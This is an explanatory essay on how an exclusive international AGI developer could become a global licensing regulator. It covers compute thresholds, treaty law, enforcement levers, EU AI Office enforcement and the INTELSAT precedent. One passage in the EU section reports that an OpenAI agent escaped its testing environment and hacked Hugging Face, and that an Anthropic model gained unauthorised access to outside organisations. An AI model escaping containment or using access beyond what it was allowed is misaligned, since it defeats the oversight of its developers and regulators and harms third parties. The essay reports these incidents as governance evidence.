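# Turning an exclusive AGI developer into a global licensing and safety regulator

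## The proposal and the institution it starts from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Since 2023, several researchers and campaign groups have proposed that a single international body, here called a consortium, should hold the exclusive right to develop such systems. The consortium would build the most capable AI in the world while its member states prevented anyone else from trying, so that no company or country would feel pressure to cut corners to get there first. Member states might later want to let other developers in. One way to do this is conversion, in which the consortium gives up its monopoly and becomes a regulator that licenses the new developers, sets their safety standards and audits their work.

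The definition of AGI matters to such a plan because it can determine when the monopoly ends. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) concede that the term has no agreed definition and use OpenAI's phrase, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The philosopher William MacAskill sets a higher bar in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note with a draft treaty attached. He defines AGI as able to do essentially all economically useful tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than people can. The draft treaty starts a five-year clock when AGI arrives and, if necessary, has an expert committee decide whether it has arrived. Under OpenAI's definition, the clock could start years earlier.

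A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. That level keeps moving and is hard to measure, so most proposals regulate the computation used in training, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, counts data preparation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run, which makes it harder for a developer to stay under a limit by splitting up the work. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take a little over a day to perform 10^24 FLOP and about three years to perform 10^27. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a developer must follow a rule, such as applying for permission or stopping.

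### MAGIC

MAGIC is the clearest example of an exclusive consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues describe it as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Exclusivity means that MAGIC would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and its member states would outlaw training above a set amount of compute anywhere else. They would order cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of the jobs they host, to refuse larger runs, and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, based on the frontier models of 2023, and would lower it as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Members would also restrict exports of advanced chips, and of the equipment for making them, to states that stay outside or break the rules.

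They compare this with CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. The comparison has limits. They say a second ITER would be too costly and complex for any single country to build, but they cite an estimate that perhaps 30 organisations, and fewer than 100, could assemble enough compute for a leading model. Only the moratorium would hold those organisations back. The monopoly could therefore end as soon as the moratorium does, and competitors could appear quickly, so the regulator would have to be ready by then.

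Researchers at the facility would put safety before speed. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs that they can interpret and whose abilities they can bound. They would move to greater capability only after proving the current level safe, and would stop building if they could not. Security would be among the tightest on Earth, with no internet connection, strict background checks and non-compete clauses for departing scientists. "Collective" means that any state could join by treaty and share in the benefits, beginning with scientific breakthroughs in narrow fields such as medicine.

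MAGIC's secrecy would be hard to reconcile with a later role as a regulator. A safety regulator has to explain its standards to the firms that must meet them, but MAGIC's scientists would work under non-disclosure agreements and could go to prison for breaking them. Hausenloy and colleagues want this secrecy because they worry that a method for getting the same capability out of a smaller model would, if it leaked, make the largest existing models far more capable. They want MAGIC to vet its safety research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

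Development below the ban would continue, some of it under regulation. Hausenloy and colleagues sketch two thresholds in a footnote. A training run that reached the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, would come under mandatory oversight by the country where it takes place, with close monitoring, stringent reporting and regular audits. A run that reached the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, would be illegal by default. National authorities, not MAGIC, would therefore regulate runs between the two thresholds. Conversion would let MAGIC license outside developers to train above the Horizon Threshold, although it would have no experience of inspecting them.

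The proposal would also change the purpose of the compute threshold. Under a moratorium, the threshold alone determines whether a training run is allowed. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a more modest use, as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating the figure. Under a licensing regime, a threshold can do little more than trigger scrutiny, which someone then has to carry out.

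The MAGIC paper contains almost nothing on what comes afterwards beyond the hope that MAGIC can "lay the groundwork for long-term, safe regulation of advanced AI". It gives no date or test for lifting the moratorium, names no successor, and makes no provision for the models and staff that a monopoly would leave behind. It also sets aside political feasibility and the legislation that a ban would require. It mentions an auditing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, only as a possible complement to MAGIC.

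### Building, making rules and judging compliance

Building AI systems, making rules for builders, and judging whether a builder has followed them are separate tasks, though easily confused. Under MAGIC, the consortium would do all the building above the limit. It would have some role in making rules, since it would help adjust that limit. It would judge compliance only in its own laboratory, where its researchers would decide whether their latest model is safe enough to build on, while member states would police everyone else.

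Conversion removes the consortium's exclusive right to build frontier models, but the consortium could either keep its own laboratory or close it. If it kept the laboratory, it would regulate an activity that it also carries out. Its rule-making would grow, because standards that once governed a single laboratory would have to suit companies with different designs and budgets. It would also have to start examining outsiders' systems, refusing some of them, and defending the refusals to companies and governments with a great deal of money at stake. Nothing in MAGIC's design would give its staff practice at this work.

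Other proposals avoid the change from developer to regulator by fixing the institution's roles at the start. *Harnessing AI*, a campaign page for a global AI treaty, would have one assembly set standards, enforce bans and develop leading AI systems through a public-private laboratory worth more than $15 billion. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) instead propose a global regime of standards, licensing and liability for civilian AI, with no laboratory at its centre.

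### Two kinds of licence

A development licence is a regulator's permission to train or deploy a model above a compute threshold, and a developer that holds one is a licensee. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a typical licensing scheme. Under its scheme, authorities grant licences based on audits and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The requirements rise with capability, from notification at the lowest level to quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development at the highest.

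A technology licence is a contract, separate from the development licence, that lets a company use the consortium's models or methods on agreed terms. A company that trains its own large model from scratch needs only a development licence, while a drug company that uses one of the consortium's small specialised models, well below the threshold, needs only a technology licence. Anyone who trains the consortium's frontier model further probably needs both.

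In Forethought's draft treaty, the international project owns whatever it develops, and transferring those rights to private companies requires a two-thirds vote. With its 52% share, the United States could not approve a transfer alone. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, from the same campaign as *Harnessing AI*, treats technology licences as a source of revenue for the proposed laboratory. Under that plan, a company could buy technology from the organisation that writes its safety rules.

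Whether development licences can replace a monopoly depends on whether the danger comes from the system or from who builds it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, combines a moratorium with a second threshold at which states must regulate, much as MAGIC does, but without a consortium. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, an online post about the draft, approved of the omission, arguing that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it makes no difference who tries. On that view, the risk lies in the system. Once there is good evidence that a kind of system is safe, a licence tied to that evidence is the natural way to regulate it, and it hardly matters who builds the system as long as they are competent.

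*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for confining some systems to one laboratory, which is that competing companies and countries cut corners. If this is right, ten licensees could be more dangerous than a single developer, even when each has presented a decent safety case. A converted consortium would then have to control the pace of development as well as its quality.

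### Who builds and who licenses in four proposals

MacAskill's scheme, the one that includes a date, is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental satellite operator that later became a private company overseen by a small body. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries that the chip supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The project would contract development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval, and under oversight to verify that they were not making it able to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. The scheme's summary is stricter and has members ban all frontier training outside the project, whereas the treaty text allows it with prior approval. Under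 either version, the project would have power over other people's training runs from its first day, while its own contractors were building AGI.

All of this is interim under the draft treaty. "Definitive arrangements" must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The treaty leaves their content open, so they could convert the developer into a regulator or make its monopoly permanent. MacAskill lists "at least a short-term monopoly" among his aims and prefers not to lock in major decisions, which suggests that he does not regard exclusivity as the natural end state. He also describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

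Cass-Beggs and colleagues divide the work among several bodies and sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Negligible-risk systems need no international rules. Developers and users of systems with manageable risk need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common global standards. Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run systems in the next tier, those of "tolerable" risk, and nobody may build the most dangerous ones until better safeguards exist. A separate agency writes the licensing standards, accredits the national bodies, and issues licences itself in countries without such a body. The laboratory needs authorisation from a political council, on the agency's recommendation, before it builds any system above the manageable tier.

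Systems can change tier in this scheme. A scientific commission keeps reassessing the risk of different kinds of model, and the council can move the boundaries between tiers. In the proposal's optimistic scenario, where capabilities advance slowly and control techniques improve, few if any models would have to stay in the joint laboratory, and licensees would take over work previously reserved for it. This is closer to conversion than anything in the other three proposals, but the laboratory never becomes a regulator, because the agency regulates from the start.

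*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is harder to classify. Comments from its early readers describe a joint developer called GUARD, with a ban on competitors, but licensing belongs to national regulators. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique that draws on Chinese experience of regulation, these regulators would uphold the licensing regime and ensure that nobody deploys a system without a valid safety case. The critique also questions whether regulators everywhere would have the political independence the plan requires. A later ControlAI brief kept licensing at the national level, with a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP. Elsewhere, ControlAI proposes establishing national AI safety institutes as the regulators.

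| Proposal | Who builds above the limit | Who licenses or approves others | Provision for later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The consortium, in its own facility | Nobody above the Horizon Threshold; national authorities oversee runs between the two thresholds | "Groundwork" for later regulation |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Companies under contract to the project | The project, for members' runs above 10^27 FLOP | Definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045 |
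| Framework Convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | A joint laboratory | National bodies under the agency's standards, or the agency itself | Systems move between tiers as assessed risk changes |
| *A Narrow Path* | GUARD, a joint developer | National regulators | Phases: first block superintelligence for 20 years, later pursue powerful AI under human control |

None of the four describes a monopoly developer giving up its monopoly and becoming the licensor, and no published plan appears to set out that step in full. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, which builds on MAGIC, would keep most frontier compute in a few secure facilities under one international organisation. A design for the conversion therefore has to combine parts of existing proposals. MAGIC supplies the monopoly, the Intelsat draft supplies a deadline, and the Framework Convention supplies a way to move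 systems out of the category reserved for the laboratory. Proposals for regulators that never build AI systems supply the licences and audits. Evidence on whether these parts would work together has to come from other industries, where some institutions have made a similar change or held both roles at once.

### Reasons for and against conversion

If member states end the consortium's exclusivity, they will have to choose who regulates the new developers, and the consortium is one candidate among several. Its greatest advantage is that its staff would have trained, tested and perhaps abandoned systems of the kind applicants want to build, which should make it harder to get a weak safety case past them. It would also already have a treaty, a membership and secure premises. Setting up a new agency takes time that the end of a moratorium may not allow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA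 for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out five phases for creating an International AI Agency, and even the last gets only as far as trial audits of data centres. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that many research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised project. A regulator with the consortium's experience might be able to admit those groups while maintaining standards.

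However, the consortium would have a stake in its own licensing decisions. It would be judging rivals to its own models, or at least departures from methods it had spent years defending. An applicant refused a license for an unfamiliar design might wonder whether the design was dangerous or just different from what the consortium was used to. The consortium may also have the wrong kind of knowledge, since making one system safe under conditions you control is different from finding the flaw in someone else's. There are also other ways to get an experienced regulator. Under the same five-phase plan, the agency grows out of a network of national safety institutes, which begin by testing companies' models, while a separate public-private partnership of allied states handles development. Where national licensing already exists, as in *A Narrow Path*, a converted consortium would have to take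 powers from regulators that are already using them, or find work that they cannot do.

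## Where the regulator's legal authority would come from

A monopoly over advanced AI would not give the consortium power over anyone else. MAGIC's exclusive right, for example, would rest on its member states banning everyone else from developing advanced AI, so a company that broke a ban would answer to its own government. MAGIC could report the company, but could not fine it, search its data centre or order it to stop.

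Lifting the bans would therefore leave companies free to train whatever they liked, without making the consortium a regulator. The simplest way to avoid this is for member states to keep the bans but exempt anyone who holds a development licence. The moratorium laws would then become licensing laws with no gap in between. Member states would also have to give somebody the legal power to grant and refuse licences.

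### From treaty to penalty

Members would first have to amend the consortium's treaty. An international organisation has, broadly, only the powers that its members give it, and the consortium's would cover building AI. The amendment would have to add the power to grant, refuse and withdraw licences, and commit members to enforcing those decisions. As a rule, an amendment binds only the members that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If twelve of fifteen members ratified, the other three could insist that the old monopoly still applied on their territory, or claim that its end had released them from all their obligations under the treaty. The founders could avoid this by writing the conversion into the original treaty and letting a set majority trigger it. Forethought's draft treaty only partly does this, because it calls for "definitive arrangements" that members might never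 agree on.

The amendment also has to specify who can change the compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews how different schemes handle this. Under the draft treaty for a global compute cap, members would meet at least once a year to review the figure. The EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order left revisions to officials, and some researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. An assembly of states could hardly act that often, so the regulator would probably need the power to change the threshold itself. That power would also let it decide which companies need a licence.

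Treaties bind states rather than companies, so each member would need a national law that requires the licence, punishes training without one, lets inspectors into data centres and gives legal effect to the regulator's decisions. Some legislatures would resist letting an international body decide what a domestic company may do, and some constitutions may not allow it. The EU avoids this problem because its regulations apply directly in every member state, but that arrangement is supported by its own courts and decades of case law, which a consortium would not have at the start.

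The law must settle whether the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous or the applicant has to prove that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over this. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show danger, and so recommends tests that would convince the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil, who wrote the compute-cap treaty, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The choice matters because, as the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged, evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. A regulator that had to prove danger could therefore lose many of the cases that worried it most. If applicants had to prove safety instead, the regulator could lawfully refuse nearly everyone, which would look like an attempt by a former monopolist to regain its monopoly.

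There also needs to be a penalty for developers who go ahead after being refused a licence. An international body has no police, so a member state would have to collect the fine or shut down the developer's data centre. Applicants need somewhere to appeal, and where they can do so depends on who refused the licence.

### One refused application under two designs

Suppose that a Canadian company applies to train a model above the threshold, and that its safety case does not convince the reviewers.

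Under direct licensing, the company applies to the international body, whose staff examine the safety case and refuse. The refusal holds in every member state, so the company cannot apply again in Japan. Canadian law already forbids unlicensed training, and the Canadian authorities must enforce it if the company goes ahead anyway. If they don't, perhaps because the company is the country's best hope in AI, the international body can only put pressure on Canada. The company can appeal only if the treaty creates a tribunal or some other route, because international organisations are usually immune from suit in national courts.

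The alternative is to certify states and let them license companies. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries whose oversight of civilian AI meets minimum international standards. A Canadian company would apply to a Canadian regulator, and the IAIO would not need to review the application. If the regulator refused a license under Canadian law, the company could challenge the refusal in a Canadian court.

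Suppose the Canadian regulator is too lenient and grants the licence despite the weak safety case. If IAIO auditors concluded that Canadian oversight had fallen below the standard, the IAIO could withdraw Canada's certificate. Other members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include Canadian AI, and could stop exporting specialised chips to Canada. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, the IAIO could make such restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading freely with Canada would risk its own certificate. Punishing a violator would then no longer require the usual coordination between states, because they would face these penalties unless they acted together to avoid imposing the restrictions.

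The regulator's authority would be modeled on aviation and shipping regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each state's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The International Maritime Organization also has no enforcement powers, but port authorities can turn away or detain ships from states that fail its standards. These penalties work because aircraft and ships must physically enter the places they serve. An AI model can cross a border as a file or serve foreign customers over the internet, so customs officers would have much less to intercept.

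Certification has a firmer legal basis than direct licensing because ordinary national law governs every refusal. It also keeps foreign inspectors out of the laboratories. Trager and colleagues think this would reassure states with leading developers, which worry about their secrets spreading. But by the time a state loses its certificate, the dangerous model may already exist, and the trade restrictions also harm companies that did nothing wrong. A refused company could also move to another certified state with a more lenient regulator.

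Certification would also waste much of the experience a converted consortium's staff have with frontier models, because they would be auditing ministries. Trager and colleagues' proposal could partly avoid this, since their IAIO could monitor companies directly for states that wanted it to. The Framework Convention goes a little further by having its agency issue licences in countries without a licensing body. Scholefield and colleagues prefer to rely on an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. A converted consortium would have little to do under that arrangement unless it joined the network or supplied its technical staff.

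### What could back up a refusal

Governments control the supply of chips and access to cloud computing and their markets. The consortium would control only the technology licences for its own models and methods. Opening development to others would change how effective the threat of withholding each of these is.

Computing hardware may be the easiest input to control internationally, as Trager and colleagues argue, partly because two companies can't hold the same chip at once. During the moratorium, a chip order large enough for frontier training would look suspicious unless it came from the consortium, but after conversion, licensees would place such orders routinely. A company refused a license might also already own enough chips for frontier training, bought for permitted work such as running existing models. Suppliers could still withhold the next generation of chips, so control over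 chips would weaken slowly.

Governments also use export controls for other purposes. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule that requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A day earlier, Singapore had joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Diplomacy affects the controls too. President Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, and he suggested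 that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A regulator that relied on American export controls would have its refusals enforced more strictly in some years, and against some countries, than others.

The threat of losing cloud access would weaken in a similar way. Under a moratorium, a cloud company only has to check the size of a job, but under licensing it has to check that the customer holds a licence covering that particular run. The threat does not affect companies with their own data centres, and the biggest cloud companies would probably be licensees themselves, with a commercial interest in rivals being refused licences. Governments are already moving to control cloud access. The November rules also restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump,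 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Market access, by contrast, becomes more useful once companies compete for customers, because losing the American or European market would hurt them. While only the consortium may build frontier models, outsiders have none to sell, so a threat to keep their models off the market means little. But a sales ban takes effect only after a model is trained, and a company could train a dangerous model and use it only for its own research, without needing customers. Import bans also require officials to work out which products contain uncertified AI. Certified and uncertified timber can look the same, so foresters track each consignment from forest to shop. Digital goods may need something similar.

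Technology licences would probably be the first source of the regulator's authority to lose its force. Many applicants might at first depend on the consortium's models, so the threat of losing them would be hard to ignore. A few years later the successful applicants would have their own models, and a company that trained from scratch would never have needed the consortium's. Enforcing safety decisions through commercial contracts would give refused applicants another reason to doubt the regulator's motives. Contracts alone are a weak basis for oversight, as the bodies left to supervise privatised satellite operators illustrate.

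### States that stay out or leave

The treaty does not bind a state that never joined, so these levers are nearly the only way to influence it. Trager and colleagues expect the threat of exclusion from AI markets to bring states in, and they accept that the regime may have to start with a small group. The threat could well work on a mid-sized economy that imports its chips and sells abroad, but it would work much less well on the United States or China, which have large home markets and their own developers. If the United States stayed out, the regime would also lack US export controls. That is one argument for including countries like Japan and the Netherlands, as MacAskill's draft does, because the members would then still have some control over the chip supply chain.

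A member that left would take its chips and scientists with it, and perhaps copies of the consortium's models. Its licensing law would stay in force until its legislature repealed it, which might give the consortium some time to respond. Under direct licensing, its companies would hold licences from a body that their country no longer recognised. The treaty could require a long notice period, end those licences when the member left, and keep the duties to protect the consortium's technology in force afterwards. Under certification, a state could lose its certificate simply by leaving, and trade restrictions would follow without anyone having to prove a violation.

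A government might also avoid the regime's rules while remaining a member, by taking over a project that the regulator had refused and moving it into the defence ministry. The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They chose this limit because arms control tends to be slow, and they did not want it to delay civilian rules. If the consortium's monopoly had also covered military training runs, a conversion that adopted the civilian limit would allow military projects that the moratorium had banned.

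### The European Commission's powers over model providers

The European Commission is probably the closest existing thing to an international body with direct power over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stricter duties apply to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, for which the Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rules cover American companies because they offer their models in Europe. However, companies don't need the Commission's permission to train or release a model, as they would under a licensing regime, so the Commission has to find grounds to step in.

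So far the Commission's AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

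In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, takes this account from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and had not independently verified it. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon about these questions. She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act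 requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A regulator that depends on companies' reports will therefore not learn of incidents the companies have failed to notice.

Several news outlets called all this an investigation, but Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. By early December, no fine or formal proceeding against a model provider had become public. The powers had been in effect for only four months, and the Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when they took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The lack of fines is therefore weak evidence about what the Commission will eventually do.

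Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts models still in testing beyond the Commission's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have no power over such escapes, and even if the official is right, it has to wait for one to happen. A converted consortium with authority over training itself would not have this problem, which is another reason to base the licensing law on the moratorium's bans rather than on rules for products on sale.

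The AI Act also divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that they share responsibility for a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which began to apply on 2 December. A converted consortium could set a size threshold, license the few companies above it that train frontier models, and leave everything below it to national regulators. This would use the consortium's expertise where it matters most, and legislatures would have to hand over fewer decisions.

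### What governments said in 2026

The United States has been the most openly hostile to an international authority. *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) reports that Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and added that his government would not allow it. He called AI "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that need careful management. An international body that could refuse a licence to an American company is close to what he was rejecting.

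His government has nonetheless agreed to work with China on narrower matters. In September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and said that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He also cautioned that their interests "will not always coincide" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After the Shenzhen meeting he announced a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of this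 gives anyone power over a company, but shared testing methods could still help a later regulator, which would need standards that both countries accept.

Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. That supports cooperation between governments but falls well short of endorsing a body with authority over them. China's ministries also opposed the November chip rule, and HeadTopics reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. China might accept chip controls more readily from an organisation in which it had a vote, though Xi did not suggest this in Shenzhen. The European Commission, meanwhile, has its own binding law and has spent the autumn enforcing it.

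Conversion would require states to have already banned their own companies from frontier training, which is far more than these governments have offered. Governments that had accepted such a ban might welcome licensing as a relaxation of it. But a ban applies equally to every country's companies, whereas under direct licensing an international panel could approve a Chinese company and refuse an American one. Certification would be easier for Washington to accept, because an American regulator would decide every American application.

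## International satellite operators that became overseers

The closest precedents for conversion are two satellite operators created by treaty between states. INTELSAT built the first global network of communications satellites and transferred it to a private company in 2001. INMARSAT, which provided satellite communications to ships, had made a similar transfer in 1999. Each treaty body continued as a residual organisation that checks whether the company keeps certain promises to the public. INTELSAT became the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), and INMARSAT became the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO). MacAskill named his proposal after INTELSAT, but ITSO's troubles came mostly after the transfer.

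### INTELSAT as judge of its rivals

Eighty-five countries founded INTELSAT in 1971, and by the mid-1990s it had 148 members and 25 satellites, according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005), a legal history of its privatisation. It was part treaty body and part business. Diplomats set general policy in an Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote. A Board of Governors ran the satellites, with votes based on each country's investment, which depended on how much it used the network. The American share was about 22% in 1999.

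INTELSAT vetted rival satellite systems, although it had no power to license anyone. Article XIV(d) of its founding agreement obliged members to consult it before they set up or used a separate satellite system for international public telecommunications. INTELSAT considered whether the new system would be technically compatible with its own and whether it would cause INTELSAT "significant economic harm". The economic test had a public purpose because INTELSAT charged every country the same rate for the same service, so busy routes helped pay for remote ones. A rival that served only the busy routes could undercut INTELSAT and leave it with the expensive ones.

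The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, complained in a 1985 order that "significant" had never been defined. (JAXA, Japan's space agency, reproduces the order on its website.) The negotiators had apparently chosen the word as a compromise between "substantial" and "any". INTELSAT therefore judged each case separately, under a procedure that its board adopted in 1977. The member described the planned services, coverage, users and traffic. INTELSAT then estimated its own costs and charges with and without that traffic, and considered anything else that seemed relevant.

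INTELSAT mostly cleared small or regional systems. Arabsat, Algeria's use of the Soviet-led Intersputnik, and a European network would all take little traffic from INTELSAT. Indonesia's Palapa satellites would link remote places in Southeast Asia that INTELSAT could not have connected economically. These approvals are weak evidence of how INTELSAT would have treated a serious competitor on its best routes.

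In November 1984, President Reagan declared that international satellite systems separate from INTELSAT were in America's national interest. INTELSAT passed a resolution urging members not to take part in any such system between the United States and Europe. According to Katkin, all of its 109 members except the United States supported the resolution. Even so, INTELSAT did not use Article XIV(d) to block the new systems. Katkin doubts that it could have enforced a veto against a determined member.

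The FCC still tried to stay within the treaty. It authorised three systems on condition that they went through the consultation, as its order in JAXA's collection records. It also barred them from connecting to public telephone networks, which protected INTELSAT's main source of income and left the newcomers with television and private corporate links. And it supplied its own definition of significant harm, based on the return that INTELSAT could expect to pay its investors in the long run:

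- If the return was at least as high as investors could earn on comparable investments, there was no harm.
- If it was lower than that but still at or above the risk-free rate, there was harm, but not significant harm.
- If it was below the risk-free rate, the harm could be significant.

If comparable investments paid 12% and risk-free government bonds paid 8%, competition could push INTELSAT's return down to 9% without the FCC calling the harm significant. This reading was generous to the newcomers, which the US government wanted to let in. INTELSAT's Director General had proposed a more structured test of five questions, including how much traffic a rival would divert. The board did not adopt the test at its June 1985 meeting, and the United States opposed any rigid numerical criteria.

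PanAmSat, an American company, launched the first of the private satellites in 1988. By 1999 more than 200 commercial satellites were in geostationary orbit, and fewer than 20 of them belonged to INTELSAT. INTELSAT also faced competition from undersea fibre-optic cables, which Hadar (1991), in *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*, lists among the changes that had weakened its position. Article XIV(d) covered only satellite systems, so a company could lay a cable across the Atlantic without consulting INTELSAT.

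One competitor sued INTELSAT and its American member company, Comsat, alleging among other things that they had delayed the compulsory consultations and boycotted rival systems. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1991 because both defendants were immune. Congress eventually addressed the complaint with a provision, reproduced in OpenJurist's *47 USC 763a*, that bars the use of technical coordination to impair competitors and requires coordination to go through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) instead of INTELSAT. The ITU, the UN agency that registers orbital positions and radio frequencies, has no satellites of its own to protect.

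A converted consortium would assess whether a rival's model was dangerous, which is a much better reason to delay it than lost revenue. But "unacceptable risk" can be as vague a standard as "significant economic harm", and a consortium that still had its own models would have a stake in how it interpreted that standard.

### How INTELSAT gave up its satellites

By the 1990s INTELSAT's competitors wanted it privatised because it paid no national taxes and nobody could sue it. Its managers also wanted to privatise, for different reasons. Conny Kullman, its Director General, told Congress in 1998 that INTELSAT had to serve the whole world without discrimination and reach decisions by consensus among 143 members, while its competitors did neither. The Assembly voted in 1999 to turn the business into an ordinary company.

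Congress set its own terms for the privatisation in the ORBIT Act of March 2000. The Act required a normal commercial company without immunities, barred the residual organisation from owning any of its shares, and required the former owners to sell down their holdings. If INTELSAT missed the deadlines, it stood to lose most of its American business, apart from basic telephone service and occasional television. The FCC also had to decide whether the privatisation would harm competition in the United States. Although 143 other states took part in the Assembly's decision, the United States had a great deal of control over how and when the privatisation happened because its market was so large.

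On 18 July 2001, INTELSAT transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets to Intelsat Ltd., a Bermuda holding company with an American subsidiary that held the FCC licences. The treaty amendments needed ratification by two-thirds of the members and did not come into force until 30 November 2004. For more than three years, the remaining intergovernmental organisation worked under a treaty that still formally described it as a satellite operator. This mismatch was tolerable for telephone calls, but an AGI consortium in the same position would be licensing outside developers while its treaty still gave it a monopoly.

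ITSO kept an Assembly and a Director General. It had to protect three "core principles": global coverage, access without discrimination, and continued service to "lifeline" countries that depended heavily on INTELSAT. The Assembly identified 69 lifeline countries by their low incomes or shortage of telephone lines, and another 27 countries or territories that had no affordable alternative. Intelsat had to offer them contracts that, until 2013, kept their prices at or below the level before privatisation.

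These duties applied only to Intelsat. Katkin notes that its competitors did not have to serve poor countries or help pay for that service, so they could compete for Intelsat's most profitable customers without the same burden. ITSO had no authority over PanAmSat or Intelsat's other competitors.

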